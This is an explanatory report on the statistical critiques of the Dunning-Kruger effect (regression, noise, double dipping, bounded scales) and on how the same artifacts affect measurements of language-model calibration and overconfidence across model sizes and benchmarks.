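The bottom quartile has an average score of 12.5 and an average self-estimate of 57.5, a gap of +45. The top quartile has an average score of 87.5 and an average self-estimate of 72.5, a gap of −15. In the three experiments in the table, the gaps average +47 and −16. Using the same bias and slope for everyone therefore comes close to reproducing the asymmetry, without assuming that low scorers are worse at judging themselves.

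Regression alone would produce gaps of +30 and −30, and the bias alone would make everyone overestimate by 15 points. When Krueger and Mueller repeated the experiment, the asymmetry disappeared once they removed either the regression or the bias, as this account predicts. They also tested possible explanations such as differences in metacognitive skill, and found no evidence that any of them accounted for the errors.

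If this account is right, the asymmetry should reverse on tasks where people think they are worse than average. With an average self-estimate of 35 and the same slope, the bottom quartile would be only 15 points too high and the top quartile 45 points too low. Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006), who called their account a noise-plus-bias model, tested this across 12 tasks. The best and worst performers were about equally accurate on moderately difficult tasks, and on harder ones the best were less accurate than the worst. This result is a serious problem for the argument from asymmetry, because a lack of skill cannot explain why the most skilled people misjudge themselves most. Kruger and Dunning had allowed for part of this in 1999, when they noted that hardly anyone overestimates their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs.

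Kruger and Dunning do have some evidence for a psychological cause among top scorers. They proposed that skilled students underestimate their rank because they assume their classmates did equally well. After grading five classmates' tests, the top quartile raised their estimates of their own rank but not of how many questions they had got right. Regression and a general bias do not predict this change. The bottom quartile saw the same kind of tests and did not significantly revise their estimates. Skilled people could have a specific misconception about others even if regression and bias produce most of the graph.

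### The same score on both axes

A person's error is their self-estimate minus their score, *y* − *x*. Plotting that error against the score puts *x* on both axes, and on the vertical axis it has a minus sign. The covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises, is then

Cov(*y* − *x*, *x*) = Cov(*x*, *y*) − Var(*x*)

where Var(*x*) is the variance of the scores. Dividing by Var(*x*) gives the slope of the error plot, *β* − 1. This is negative whenever self-estimates rise by less than one point for each point of score, which they nearly always do. If *x* and *y* are unrelated and equally spread out, the correlation between error and score is about −0.71, which most psychologists would consider very strong.

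Blair Fix's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* (2022) illustrates this with a story. A team tests 1,000 people, finds no relationship between their scores and their self-estimates, and then subtracts one from the other. A huge effect appears, with unskilled people wildly overconfident and skilled people too modest. The team later learns that a colleague had lost the data and replaced them with random numbers. Fix concludes that the effect "has nothing to do with human psychology" and is a case of correlating a variable with itself. He calls this autocorrelation, though statisticians usually use that word for a series' correlation with its own earlier values.

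The algebra is correct, but the conclusion does not follow. If everyone knew their own score exactly, *y* would equal *x*, and the covariance would be zero even though *x* is still on both axes. It would also be zero if everyone overestimated themselves by exactly 15 points. The shared term therefore does not force a negative result. The result is negative because the slope is below 1, which reflects how people judge themselves. The first commenter on Fix's post makes this objection, arguing that Fix's random numbers describe people who have no idea how good they are, when data with no Dunning-Kruger effect would describe people who know perfectly.

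Fix is right that the error plot can mislead. It contains no more information than a plot of self-estimates against scores, but it makes a weak relationship look strong. Nuhfer and colleagues list plots of *y* − *x* against *x* among troublesome graphs, along with line charts of quartile averages. They recommend a scatterplot of self-estimates against scores, with one point per person.

The result also depends on which variable the researcher uses to sort people. If we group Gaze's invented people by self-estimate instead of score, those who rate themselves lowest estimate 12.5 on average but score 50, so they seem to underestimate themselves by 37.5 points. Gelman recommends putting the prediction on the horizontal axis and the actual result on the vertical axis, because the slope in the usual arrangement falls below 1 "just from natural variation".

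Even sensible self-estimates can produce the 1999 pattern. Suppose students have limited information about how they did, and each makes the best forecast that information allows. Their forecasts are then perfectly calibrated, so students who predict the 30th percentile, for example, score at the 30th percentile on average. The forecasts vary less than the scores, because a forecaster with little information stays near the average. If the correlation between forecasts and scores is *ρ*, the slope of forecasts on scores is *ρ*². A correlation of 0.6 gives a slope of 0.36, so the bottom quartile forecasts about the 36th percentile on average and overestimates itself by 24 points, while the top quartile underestimates itself by 24.

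These students predicted their scores as well as they could with the information they had. They look perfectly calibrated when grouped by predicted score, but the lowest scorers look overconfident when students are grouped by actual score. Calibration charts for language models usually avoid this problem by grouping answers by confidence. The problem returns when a researcher groups models or questions by accuracy and then compares their overconfidence.

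### One noisy score used twice

A test score reflects luck as well as skill. Some people land in the bottom quartile because they misread a question or guessed badly, and their self-estimates may look inflated only because their scores understate their skill. The graph uses the same score to put them in the bottom quartile and to calculate how far they overestimated themselves. The British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* calls this "double dipping".

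A test's reliability measures how far its scores reflect lasting differences between people. If it is 0.8, people who take a second, equivalent test keep on average 80% of their distance from the mean. The bottom quartile on the first test averaged 12.5 and would average 50 − 0.8 × 37.5 = 20 on the second. If these people's self-estimates average 57.5, as in the example with bias, they overestimate themselves by 45 points measured against the first test and by 37.5 against the second. Bad luck on the first test therefore accounts for 7.5 of the 45 points. With a reliability of 0.5, it would account for almost 19.

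This part of the dispute is about true artifacts, since people who scored low only because they were unlucky did not overestimate their ability. In a 2002 reply to Krueger and Mueller, Kruger and Dunning objected that the critics had used unreliable tests. They also reanalysed their own data with the critics' correction for unreliability and reported that regression to the mean and the better-than-average bias still could not explain the results.

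Much of the gap would plausibly remain after correcting for the test's unreliability. The standard correction divides the slope by the test's reliability, so a slope of 0.2 becomes 0.25 when reliability is 0.8. The corrected slope would reach 1 only if reliability were 0.2, which would make the test nearly worthless. But the correction removes only the luck in the scores, not the noise in people's self-estimates or any general bias. A remaining gap would therefore show that low scorers do overestimate themselves, but it wouldn't identify the reason. Some later studies avoid the problem of luck in the scores by ranking people on one set of questions and measuring their error on another.

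A score can also be noisy because the person was not trying. In *Unskilled but Aware of It*, Nuhfer and Fleisher (2026) compared 11,229 real results on a science literacy test with the same number of simulated random guessers. They estimate that at least 90% of the participants took the test seriously, judged themselves reasonably well and were about as likely to underestimate their scores as to overestimate them. Random guessers could account for nearly all of those who grossly overestimated. This is plausible for a test with little at stake, but a match with simulated guessers does not prove that the real people were guessing, because someone who knew little but felt confident can have the same low score and high self-rating as someone who guessed carelessly.

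### Scales with a floor and a ceiling

Someone who scores 2 out of 100 can overestimate their score by 98 points but underestimate it by only 2. For someone who scores 98, these limits are reversed. A bounded scale can therefore push average errors upward at the bottom and downward at the top, even if people at every level are equally good judges. *How Random Noise and a Graphical Convention Subverted Behavioral Scientists' Explanations* (Nuhfer, Fleisher and colleagues, 2017) lists these floor and ceiling effects among the features of the data that researchers easily mistake for psychological effects.

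Magnus and Peresetsky built a full model of the idea. They used predictions from 665 economics students in Moscow who took a statistics exam in two halves. After the first half, the students predicted their total grade out of 100. A prediction within three points of the grade earned a bonus point, which gave them a reason to be accurate. The researchers shifted each year's predictions so that their average matched that year's average grade, which removed any general optimism or pessimism.

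In the model, each student has an unbiased hunch about their grade,

*y*\* = *x* + *ε*

where *ε* is random error with the same spread for weak and strong students. If the hunch falls between 0 and 100, the student reports it. If it falls below 0, they report a small positive number instead, and if it falls above 100, they report a number somewhat below 100. The average prediction then follows an S-shaped curve, too high for weak students and too low for strong ones. Magnus and Peresetsky describe the fit as near-perfect and conclude that the Dunning-Kruger effect is a statistical artifact.

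This is a better demonstration than random data because the students in the model know a good deal about their own performance, but the model needs too much error to fit the data closely. The researchers estimated it by maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed predictions most probable. This gave the error a standard deviation of about 12.7 points, which agrees with the students' actual errors, but the resulting curve did not match the data well at high grades, where there were few students. A second method, which fitted the curve directly to the average predictions, produced a very close fit but put the standard deviation at 29.6 points, more than twice the spread of the real errors.

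When the errors have the smaller standard deviation, 12.5, the limits of 0 and 100 have little effect over most of the scale. The average grade was about 40, more than three standard deviations above 0, so a student with that grade would almost never have a hunch below 0. In a simpler version of the model, where hunches below 0 become 0 and hunches above 100 become 100, a student who earns 10 predicts 11.5 on average if the standard deviation is 12.5, and about 17.6 if it is 30.

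This simpler version also cannot reproduce the 1999 results by itself. Unbiased errors on a scale from 0 to 100, however large, can raise a low scorer's average estimate toward 50 but not past it, and Kruger and Dunning's bottom quartile put themselves in the 62nd percentile. Reproducing that result also requires a bias toward high self-estimates, which the limits of the scale do not create.

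## What remains of the Dunning-Kruger effect after better tests?

Kruger and Dunning's quartile graph mixes bad luck on the test, errors in self-assessment that everyone makes, and any special inability of unskilled people to see their own mistakes. Researchers have since designed tests to separate these. When researchers remove the effect of luck, much of the overestimation among low scorers remains. The evidence for a special inability is weaker, and where studies find one, it is small.

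### A second measure of skill

In *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence* (2017), Feld, Sauermann and De Grip asked economics students at Maastricht University to predict their grade on an exam four weeks away. Grades ran from 0 to 10, and students whose prediction was within 0.25 points of their real grade entered a draw for a €20 voucher. The final sample was 67 students.

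Feld and colleagues treat a grade as skill plus luck, *p* = *s* + *ε*, to work out how far using the same grade twice distorts the result. If *b* is the true slope of overconfidence on skill, plotting overestimation against grades adds a bias of

−(1 + *b*) × Var(*ε*) / Var(*p*)

If overconfidence had nothing to do with skill and luck accounted for half the variation in grades, the plot would still show a slope of −0.5.

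To remove this bias, the researchers used each student's first-year grade average as an instrument, meaning a second measure that reflects the same skill but not the same luck. They predicted exam grades from the grade averages, then related overestimation to the predicted grades. The slope of that relationship shrank from −0.77 to −0.60. According to the fitted line, a student at the 10th percentile of predicted grades overestimated by about 1.8 points, and one at the 90th underestimated by 0.2.

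Good luck in the first year may have made some students more confident, which would hide part of the effect, so Feld and colleagues consider −0.60 a lower bound on its size. The result doesn't explain why weak students were too optimistic. The predictions averaged 7.1 and varied less than half as much as the grades. If every student had predicted a 7, the slope would have been −1, even with no difference in insight between weak and strong students.

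Krueger and Mueller had used a second test in a simpler way in 2002, calculating overestimation from one test and plotting it against the score on the other. This prevents luck on one test from affecting both measures, but luck in the second score still makes it a noisy measure of skill, which pulls the slope toward zero. Their difficult test had a test-retest correlation of only 0.17, and their easy one 0.56. Feld and colleagues suggest that this noise could be why Krueger and Mueller found no effect.

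A 2008 study by Joyce Ehrlinger, with Dunning, Kruger and others, made the opposite mistake by dividing the slope of overestimation by the test's reliability. Luck usually makes that slope too steep, and dividing by a number below 1 makes it even steeper. In the Maastricht data, where the two slopes imply a reliability of about 0.58, this correction would change the slope from −0.77 to −1.33. That would mean more skilled students rated themselves lower, which is hard to believe.

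### Wider scatter or a bent line

If low scorers are especially bad at judging their own ability, their self-estimates should be more scattered than other people's or rise less with actual ability. *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (Gignac and Zajenkowski, 2020) tested for both patterns in 929 people from the general community. Participants rated their own intelligence and took the Advanced Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning.

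The Glejser test checks whether self-estimates are more scattered at some scores than at others. It fits a straight line that predicts self-estimates from scores, then correlates each person's distance from the line with their score. A negative correlation means that low scorers' self-estimates are more scattered. Gignac and Zajenkowski found a correlation of −0.05, which was not statistically significant.

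Quadratic regression checks for a bend by adding a squared term to the line:

*y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*²

If *c* is positive and the line rises throughout, it gets steeper as ability increases, so self-estimates follow ability more closely among more able people. Gignac and Zajenkowski found that the relationship was almost entirely linear.

These tests improve on the quartile graph because a shared better-than-average bias and ordinary regression toward the mean don't necessarily bend the line or widen the scatter at one end. But the Glejser test measures how far each self-estimate is from the typical self-estimate at that score, not from the person's actual score. If every low scorer overestimated by exactly 40 points, their self-estimates would have no scatter around the typical one, and the test would miss the overestimation.

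Hiller (2023) argued in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* that the null result probably came from how the researchers coded the self-estimates. Participants had marked one of 25 boxes to compare themselves with other people. Gignac and Zajenkowski counted the middle box as an IQ of 100 and each step as five points, so box 20 became an IQ of 135, the 99th percentile. Hiller thinks a person who marks box 20 more likely means the 80th percentile, or an IQ of about 112. If he is right, the coding shrank the overestimates of people with low scores and inflated those of people with high scores.

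This objection is only partly convincing. Multiplying the box numbers by five and adding 35 cannot change the outcome of either test, because it stretches every distance from the line by the same factor. But the outcome could change if the boxes stand for unequal steps, as they do on Hiller's preferred scale, where moving up one box adds 1.5 IQ points in the middle and 7.5 at the top. He recommended rerunning the tests on that scale but had no results from doing so, and he acknowledged that he had not tested his assumption about what participants meant.

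Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues (2022), in *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?*, had already used a method close to one Hiller recommends. Their 281 participants saw a graph of how IQ is distributed before placing themselves on the scale. The quartile method showed a Dunning-Kruger effect for general, verbal and spatial intelligence, but the newer tests gave some support for the effect only in verbal intelligence. So the absence of an effect in general intelligence doesn't seem to depend on the 25 boxes, though most of these participants were university students, and probably few had very low scores. Curtis Dunkel and colleagues reported a small, significant effect in a 2023 replication, but they used coarse four- and six-point ratings, and Hiller sees similar problems in how they converted those ratings to IQ.

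Small samples are another reason to be careful with null results. In *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues (2024) asked two groups, of 425 and 317 people, to think of creative uses for objects such as a brick or a car tire. Participants rated themselves before and after the task, both in general and compared with others. The quartile method showed the effect in all eight comparisons. All eight Glejser correlations were also negative, but they were small (−0.05 to −0.13), and only one kind of self-rating gave a significant result in both groups. The quadratic test gave one significant result, which did not replicate. Lebuda and colleagues note that reliably detecting a correlation of 0.1 takes more than 780 people, so they could easily have missed a small difference in accuracy.

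### Rational people who misjudge their answers

In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths collected much larger samples. They gave 3,515 people a 20-question grammar test and 3,543 people a 20-question logic test, with questions as close as they could get to the 1999 originals. Participants then estimated how many questions they had got right.

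The researchers modelled each participant as a rational person who starts with a belief about their ability, judges whether each answer was right, and updates the belief. The chance of misjudging an answer is *ε*. Unreliable judgements keep people's estimates close to their starting belief, so if that belief is optimistic, the model reproduces the 1999 graph even when *ε* is the same for everyone.

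In the second version of the model, people who score higher are also better at judging their answers:

*ε*<sub>p</sub> = *ε*<sub>0</sub> − *α* × (share of questions answered correctly)

This version fitted both datasets better, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. On the logic test, someone with every answer wrong had an estimated 50% chance of misjudging an answer, the same as guessing, compared with 35% for someone with every answer right. On the grammar test, the estimates were 45% and 35%. Jansen and colleagues also found that averages by quartile could not clearly distinguish the two versions, which differ most at the extremes.

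This is the best statistical evidence for Kruger and Dunning's original explanation, but letting *ε* vary reduced the squared error by only about 1% for grammar and 1.6% for logic. The model also estimates skill from the same test that participants were judging. With five options per question, pure guessing gives an average of 4 out of 20, so many people who scored lower were probably unlucky, which would make their overestimation look larger than it was.

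Gignac (2024), in *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, examined two samples that match those of Jansen and colleagues in subject and size, so he probably used the same data. He compared a straight line with a LOESS curve, which follows local patterns in the data. The curve showed at most 7 to 9 percentile points more overestimation than the line. This gap affected only about 0.2% of participants, or roughly seven people in each sample, all of whom had scored at chance level. Gignac also warned that scores are much less reliable at the extremes, which can produce the same kind of bend in the curve.

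These two conclusions are compatible because Jansen and colleagues tested whether a difference exists, while Gignac measured its size. Gignac's figure covers only the overestimation beyond what a straight line predicts, and the line itself can include a great deal of overestimation. In Jansen and colleagues' grammar sample, for example, participants thought on average that they had answered 12.5 questions correctly, when they had answered 10.2.

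### Is poor self-knowledge the cause?

A study can also test the proposed cause directly by asking for a confidence rating after every question. *Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) did this with 151 current and former university students, following a preregistered plan. Participants attempted 48 pattern puzzles that measured their skill, then another 90 in which they rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. At the end, they estimated their score and rank on the second set.

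Less skilled students still overestimated themselves more when their skill was measured on a separate first set of puzzles, so luck on the second set could not have created the pattern. Skill correlated at −0.57 with errors in estimated rank and −0.43 with errors in estimated score.

The confidence ratings allowed the researchers to separate two kinds of self-knowledge. Metacognitive sensitivity is close to what this report calls discrimination. Metacognitive efficiency is that sensitivity divided by the person's ability to do the puzzles:

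efficiency = meta-*d*′ / *d*′

*d*′ measures how well a person distinguishes right from wrong solutions, and meta-*d*′ is the value of *d*′ that would produce their confidence ratings if they made full use of what they knew. A weak student with little information about a puzzle may have low sensitivity but still use that information as efficiently as a strong student.

McIntosh and colleagues found roughly this. Sensitivity rose with performance (a correlation of 0.66), while efficiency was not clearly related to it (−0.13). Weak students were also less confident than strong ones, even after the researchers adjusted for how often each student was right.

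The researchers then used path analysis, which divides a correlation into the routes that might produce it. They dropped routes that made no clear contribution, which left these estimates:

| Route from skill to error | Error in estimated rank | Error in estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| Through performance on the second set | −0.68 | −0.45 |
| Through metacognition | +0.14 | +0.15 |
| Total | −0.54 | −0.30 |

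Differences in metacognition slightly weakened the Dunning-Kruger pattern instead of producing it. This result is fairly clear for rank but less clear for scores, where no single route was significant until the researchers simplified the model.

Performance plays a large role in error partly because error is calculated as self-estimate minus performance, and the two correlated at only 0.43 for rank and 0.47 for score. The path analysis is good evidence against one explanation of why self-estimates rise so slowly with performance, but it doesn't provide another. McIntosh and colleagues favour the noise-plus-bias account, which fits their score data well. The average estimate was 62 and the average performance was 78, and errors were larger at the top than at the bottom, the reverse of the 1999 pattern.

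Dunning draws the opposite conclusion in Nautilus' *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026), where he describes but does not name what is almost certainly this study. He argues that skilled people judged their answers better because expertise helped with both answering and judging, as he and Kruger had proposed, and that "in real life, there is no separation" between the two. He is right that sensitivity rose with performance, but his argument does not address the path analysis, in which lower sensitivity failed to account for the overestimation.

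### Dunning's reply

Before that study appeared, Dunning had defended the effect at greater length in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (2022). He was replying to an article in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, in which Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala presented the effect as a statistical artifact. Dunning complained that they had left out the modelling by Jansen and colleagues and the studies that correct for regression, citing Feld and colleagues and Ehrlinger's 2008 paper. Feld and colleagues do support his claim that the pattern remains after correction. Ehrlinger's paper is weaker support, because Feld and colleagues had shown that its correction exaggerates the effect.

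Like Gelman, he also pointed out that the misjudgements are real whatever their cause. In one study of more than 1,100 medical students, those who got a D+ or lower on an obstetrics and gynaecology exam had expected a B− on average. Patients have reason to worry about such overestimates even if noise and bias explain them completely.

Dunning's best argument for a psychological cause comes from research on misconceptions. For example, £100 invested at 5% compound interest grows to £265 in 20 years, but some people add £5 a year and answer £200. They are confident because they are applying a rule, while people without a rule are more aware that they don't know. Dunning reports that the effect is strongest when people hold such systematic misconceptions. A general tendency to guess near the middle would not produce this pattern. McIntosh and colleagues accept that a mistaken rule can produce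 confident errors, but regard such errors as special cases.

### Recent disagreements

Newer work has not settled the dispute. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, a poster on a study of 383 undergraduates, Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien (2026) reported that low performers on an English test were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers. This supports Kruger and Dunning's explanation and conflicts with the lower confidence that McIntosh and colleagues found among weak students. The difference may come from the task, since people can follow a wrong grammar rule with complete confidence but usually notice when they haven't solved a pattern puzzle.

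According to the University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head*, Chris Dawson and David de Meza reanalysed data from thousands of people and found that the most able tend to be the most overconfident, the reverse of the usual conclusion. Their method allows for randomness in both scores and predictions, and the result depends on how much of people's misjudgement it treats as random. Allowing for luck in the scores is clearly right, but noise in the predictions may be part of the poor self-knowledge that Kruger and Dunning set out to explain.

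### Lessons for other studies of overconfidence

A striking number may mean little until we compare it with a null model, which describes what the data would look like without the proposed effect. Dunning cites a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation. Thirty-six failed, and only three of those realised it before seeing a video of themselves. But suppose none of the 95 could judge their own performance and all assumed they had passed. Then none of the 36 would have recognised their failure, and the other 59 would have been right without any more insight.

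Measuring ability independently removes the shared luck but doesn't show what causes any remaining pattern. To find out, a study has to measure or change the supposed cause, as McIntosh and colleagues did with confidence ratings and Kruger and Dunning did in 1999 with their lesson on logic puzzles.

A correction can also remove a real effect. *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Alexander Hall and Kevin Smith of 1,985 students at the University of Nebraska, who averaged about 60% on a politics test and rated their own knowledge modestly. Hall and Smith sorted the students into fifths by test score, then subtracted each student's test-score fifth from their self-rating fifth. Average overconfidence was about zero in all eleven semesters. If both sets of fifths came from the same students, the average would be close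 to zero even if every student were very overconfident, because the subtraction compares only their relative positions. Researchers can catch such problems by simulating data with a known effect and checking that their method finds it.

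## Does overconfidence change with model ability?

Overconfidence is average stated confidence minus accuracy, so it can fall because a model states lower confidence or because it gets more answers right. When researchers compare small and large language models on the same questions, accuracy usually changes much more than confidence. Larger models therefore tend to look less overconfident, contrary to the reported decline in reliability.

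### What a fixed rule would produce

Suppose every model sets its confidence by the same rule, whatever its size:

confidence = 0.65 + 0.25 × accuracy

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

overconfidence = 0.65 − 0.75 × accuracy

A model that gets 40% of a test right is 75% confident on average, so it is overconfident by 35 percentage points. A model that gets 90% right is 87.5% confident, so it is underconfident by 2.5 points. The more accurate model looks much better calibrated, although both follow the same rule. This is regression toward the mean again, because confidence rises by less than one point for each point of accuracy.

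On a fixed test, regression makes overconfidence fall as models improve, so if a study finds that overconfidence rises with ability on the same questions, regression cannot be the reason.

Switching to a harder test can raise measured overconfidence, though, and developers do switch once models master the old one. If the better model gets only 30% of the new test right, its confidence under the rule is 72.5%, so it is overconfident by 42.5 points. Comparing this with the weaker model's 35 points on the old test would make it look as if overconfidence had grown with ability.

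The gap between models' confidence and their accuracy can be large on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions. Scale Labs, which publishes a leaderboard for the test, calculates calibration error from the confidence each model states. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's February 2026 figures for eight models. The four weakest got 4% to 8% of the questions right and had calibration errors of 77% to 83%. The three strongest got 32% to 46% right and had errors of 46% to 50%. By comparison, the models that Michael and colleagues tested on easier questions were overconfident by only nine points.

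These figures also give a rough idea of how confident the eight models were. A model's calibration error is at least as large as the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, so adding that error to its accuracy gives an upper limit on its average confidence. The limits range from 80% to 96% and show no clear trend with accuracy, as we would expect if all eight models were very confident and differed mainly in how often they were right.

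Mistakes in the answer key can add to the gap. According to the same article, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the test's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. If so, a model that was certain of the true answer to every such question would score about 70% and look overconfident by about 30 points.

### Confidence that hardly moves

The clearest evidence of nearly constant confidence comes from small models. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested eleven shaped-up models from three families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered the same questions from ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), and gave each answer a confidence score from 0 to 100.

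These are the results for the Qwen2.5 family on the science test. To calculate the calibration error, Shen sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 |
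| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 |

The calibration error almost disappeared as the models grew. But the median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests, including those that were right about a quarter of the time. Shen concludes that calibration improved because accuracy rose towards a fixed level of confidence, and that larger models did not hedge more.

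*Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding that calibration tends to improve with size, mostly because accuracy rises. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also notes that earlier studies repeatedly found larger models better calibrated, but its own measures, which test how robust confidence estimates are to variations in language, improved only mildly and inconsistently with size.

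This kind of improvement still matters to users, whether it comes from a change in confidence or in accuracy. A model that says it is 90% sure is more useful if it is right 90% of the time than if it is right 30% of the time. But the improvement may not hold on harder questions. On TruthfulQA, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 78.5% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.129, more than five times its calibration error on the science test.

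The pattern is less simple among the strongest commercial models, some of which are now underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

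Within each generation of a developer's models, the larger model had the better Brier score. This score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which is worse than the 0.1875 a model would get by guessing at random and always reporting 25% confidence.

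However, the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.09 if it is always 90% confident and 0.24 if it is always 60% confident. A larger model can therefore get a better score without being better calibrated. Flash-Lite's result is too poor for this to explain fully, since a model with no knowledge could have scored 0.1875 by reporting chance-level confidence.

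The benchmark is weaker evidence for another conclusion drawn from it, that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, but the two models' Brier scores both round to 0.103.

### Looking only at wrong answers

Some reports measure how confident models are when they are wrong. This confidence can rise even when every model is perfectly calibrated, so it is not a direct measure of overconfidence.

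Suppose a small model and a large model take the same test of 1,000 questions. Each has a 90% chance of correctly answering a question that is familiar to it, and a 30% chance if the question is unfamiliar. Both report these exact chances as their confidence. The only difference is that more of the questions are familiar to the large model.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions | 200 | 800 |
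| Unfamiliar questions | 800 | 200 |
| Wrong answers at 90% confidence | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong answers at 30% confidence | 560 | 140 |
| All wrong answers | 580 | 220 |
| Average confidence when wrong | 32% | 52% |

When wrong, the large model is on average 20 points more confident than the small one, because it avoids most of the small model's low-confidence errors. This is a composition effect, since the two models behave identically within each type of question, familiar or unfamiliar.

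The table also shows why users might feel that the larger model has become worse. The larger model gives four times as many answers with 90% confidence, so it makes 80 highly confident errors while the small model makes 20. Each of these answers is as trustworthy as before, but anyone who remembers mainly the confident errors will remember more of them from the larger model.

### A Dunning-Kruger effect in code models?

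*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) examines whether weaker models overestimate themselves more, as Kruger and Dunning claimed of people. The study tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral 7B, on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. It reports more overconfidence in weaker models and in languages that models handle badly, such as COBOL and Prolog.

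The graphs order the languages by performance and plot actual performance and stated confidence as two lines. Kruger and Dunning's quartile graph has much the same design and the same weakness. The gap could be widest where performance is worst even if the models judged their answers equally well in every language. The paper mentions that the effect might be purely statistical but does not test this.

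A more basic problem is that the paper's correlations don't use the definition of overconfidence in its methods section, which is perceived performance minus actual performance. The tables instead use absolute confidence minus relative confidence (labelled "AC − RC"). Absolute confidence is the score from 0 to 1 that a model gives with each answer. To measure relative confidence, the researchers showed a model two questions at a time and asked which one it was more confident of answering. They then turned these choices into ratings with methods such as Elo, the chess rating system. Neither measure depends on whether the answers were right, so the difference between them cannot show whether a model overestimated its performance.

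Relative confidence does not measure perceived performance well. The paper rescales each model's ratings so that its lowest-rated question gets 0 and its highest-rated gets 1. Even a model that is sure of every answer will have a question at 0, and a model that expects to fail every question will have one at 1, so the average rescaled rating does not show how many questions a model expects to get right. The paper reports that relative confidence is higher than actual performance for weak models and lower for strong ones, and suggests that strong models may be underconfident, but the rescaling alone could produce this pattern.

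The correlations also have the wrong sign for a Dunning-Kruger effect. If overestimation fell as performance rose, the correlation would be negative, but the paper reports positive correlations of 0.775, 0.640 and 0.592, depending on the method. At one point it states that overestimation is higher for models and languages with better performance, yet elsewhere it treats a larger positive correlation as a stronger Dunning-Kruger effect.

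The paper reports the same three correlations, with the same p-values, for its comparison of 37 languages and its comparison of six models. The smallest p-value, about 0.00000002, is too small for six models. They can be ranked in only 720 ways, so even a perfect match between two rankings would have a p-value of about 0.003. The reported values are about right for 37 data points, so they probably belong to the languages and were printed in the rows for the models by mistake. The paper also gives the same three correlations as the baseline in an experiment on specialised models, although that experiment used only eight languages.

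The raw confidence and accuracy scores may still be sound, and the researchers say they have released their benchmarks and predictions. But the published correlations are not evidence that either weaker or stronger models are worse at judging their own answers.

### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described this hard-easy effect in 1977. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is regression: difficulty affects accuracy more directly than it affects confidence, so accuracy drops further than confidence when questions get harder.

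The eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested showed the same hard-easy effect. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6% correct, and underconfident on easier science and reading questions. The researchers call this finding new for AI, but *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models showed the effect while smaller ones were overconfident on both easy and hard questions.

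Comparing different tests leaves some doubt about the cause, because logic puzzles and science questions differ in more than difficulty. Michael and colleagues therefore designed LifeEval, in which every question has the same form. Each question gives a person's sex and minimum age, for example a man who has lived to at least 80. The model predicts the age at which the person will die, then estimates the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

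The researchers calculated the actual probability from United States government life tables, which removes two problems with the original Dunning-Kruger graph. Luck cannot distort the model's score, because the score is the true probability that its answer is right, regardless of what happened to any particular person. The measure of difficulty is also independent of the model's own performance, because it is 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess would succeed.

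At the hardest setting, within one year, the models were 34.2% confident on average and the actual probability was 9.6%. Within 20 years, they were 80.5% confident and the actual probability was 92.0%.

The researchers then calculated how steeply each model's overconfidence rises with difficulty. A model that reports the same confidence on every question has a slope close to 1, because each extra point of difficulty lowers its real probability of being correct by about a point. A model whose confidence falls as fast as that probability has a slope of 0. In the table, overconfidence is the difference between the two columns before it.

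| | Actual probability | Stated confidence | Overconfidence | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models (average) | 54.2% | 53.5% | −0.7 | 0.168 |
| Six chat models (average) | 52.8% | 66.5% | +13.7 | 0.732 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48.4% | 59.9% | +11.5 | 0.941 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 53.5% | 72.0% | +18.5 | 0.874 |

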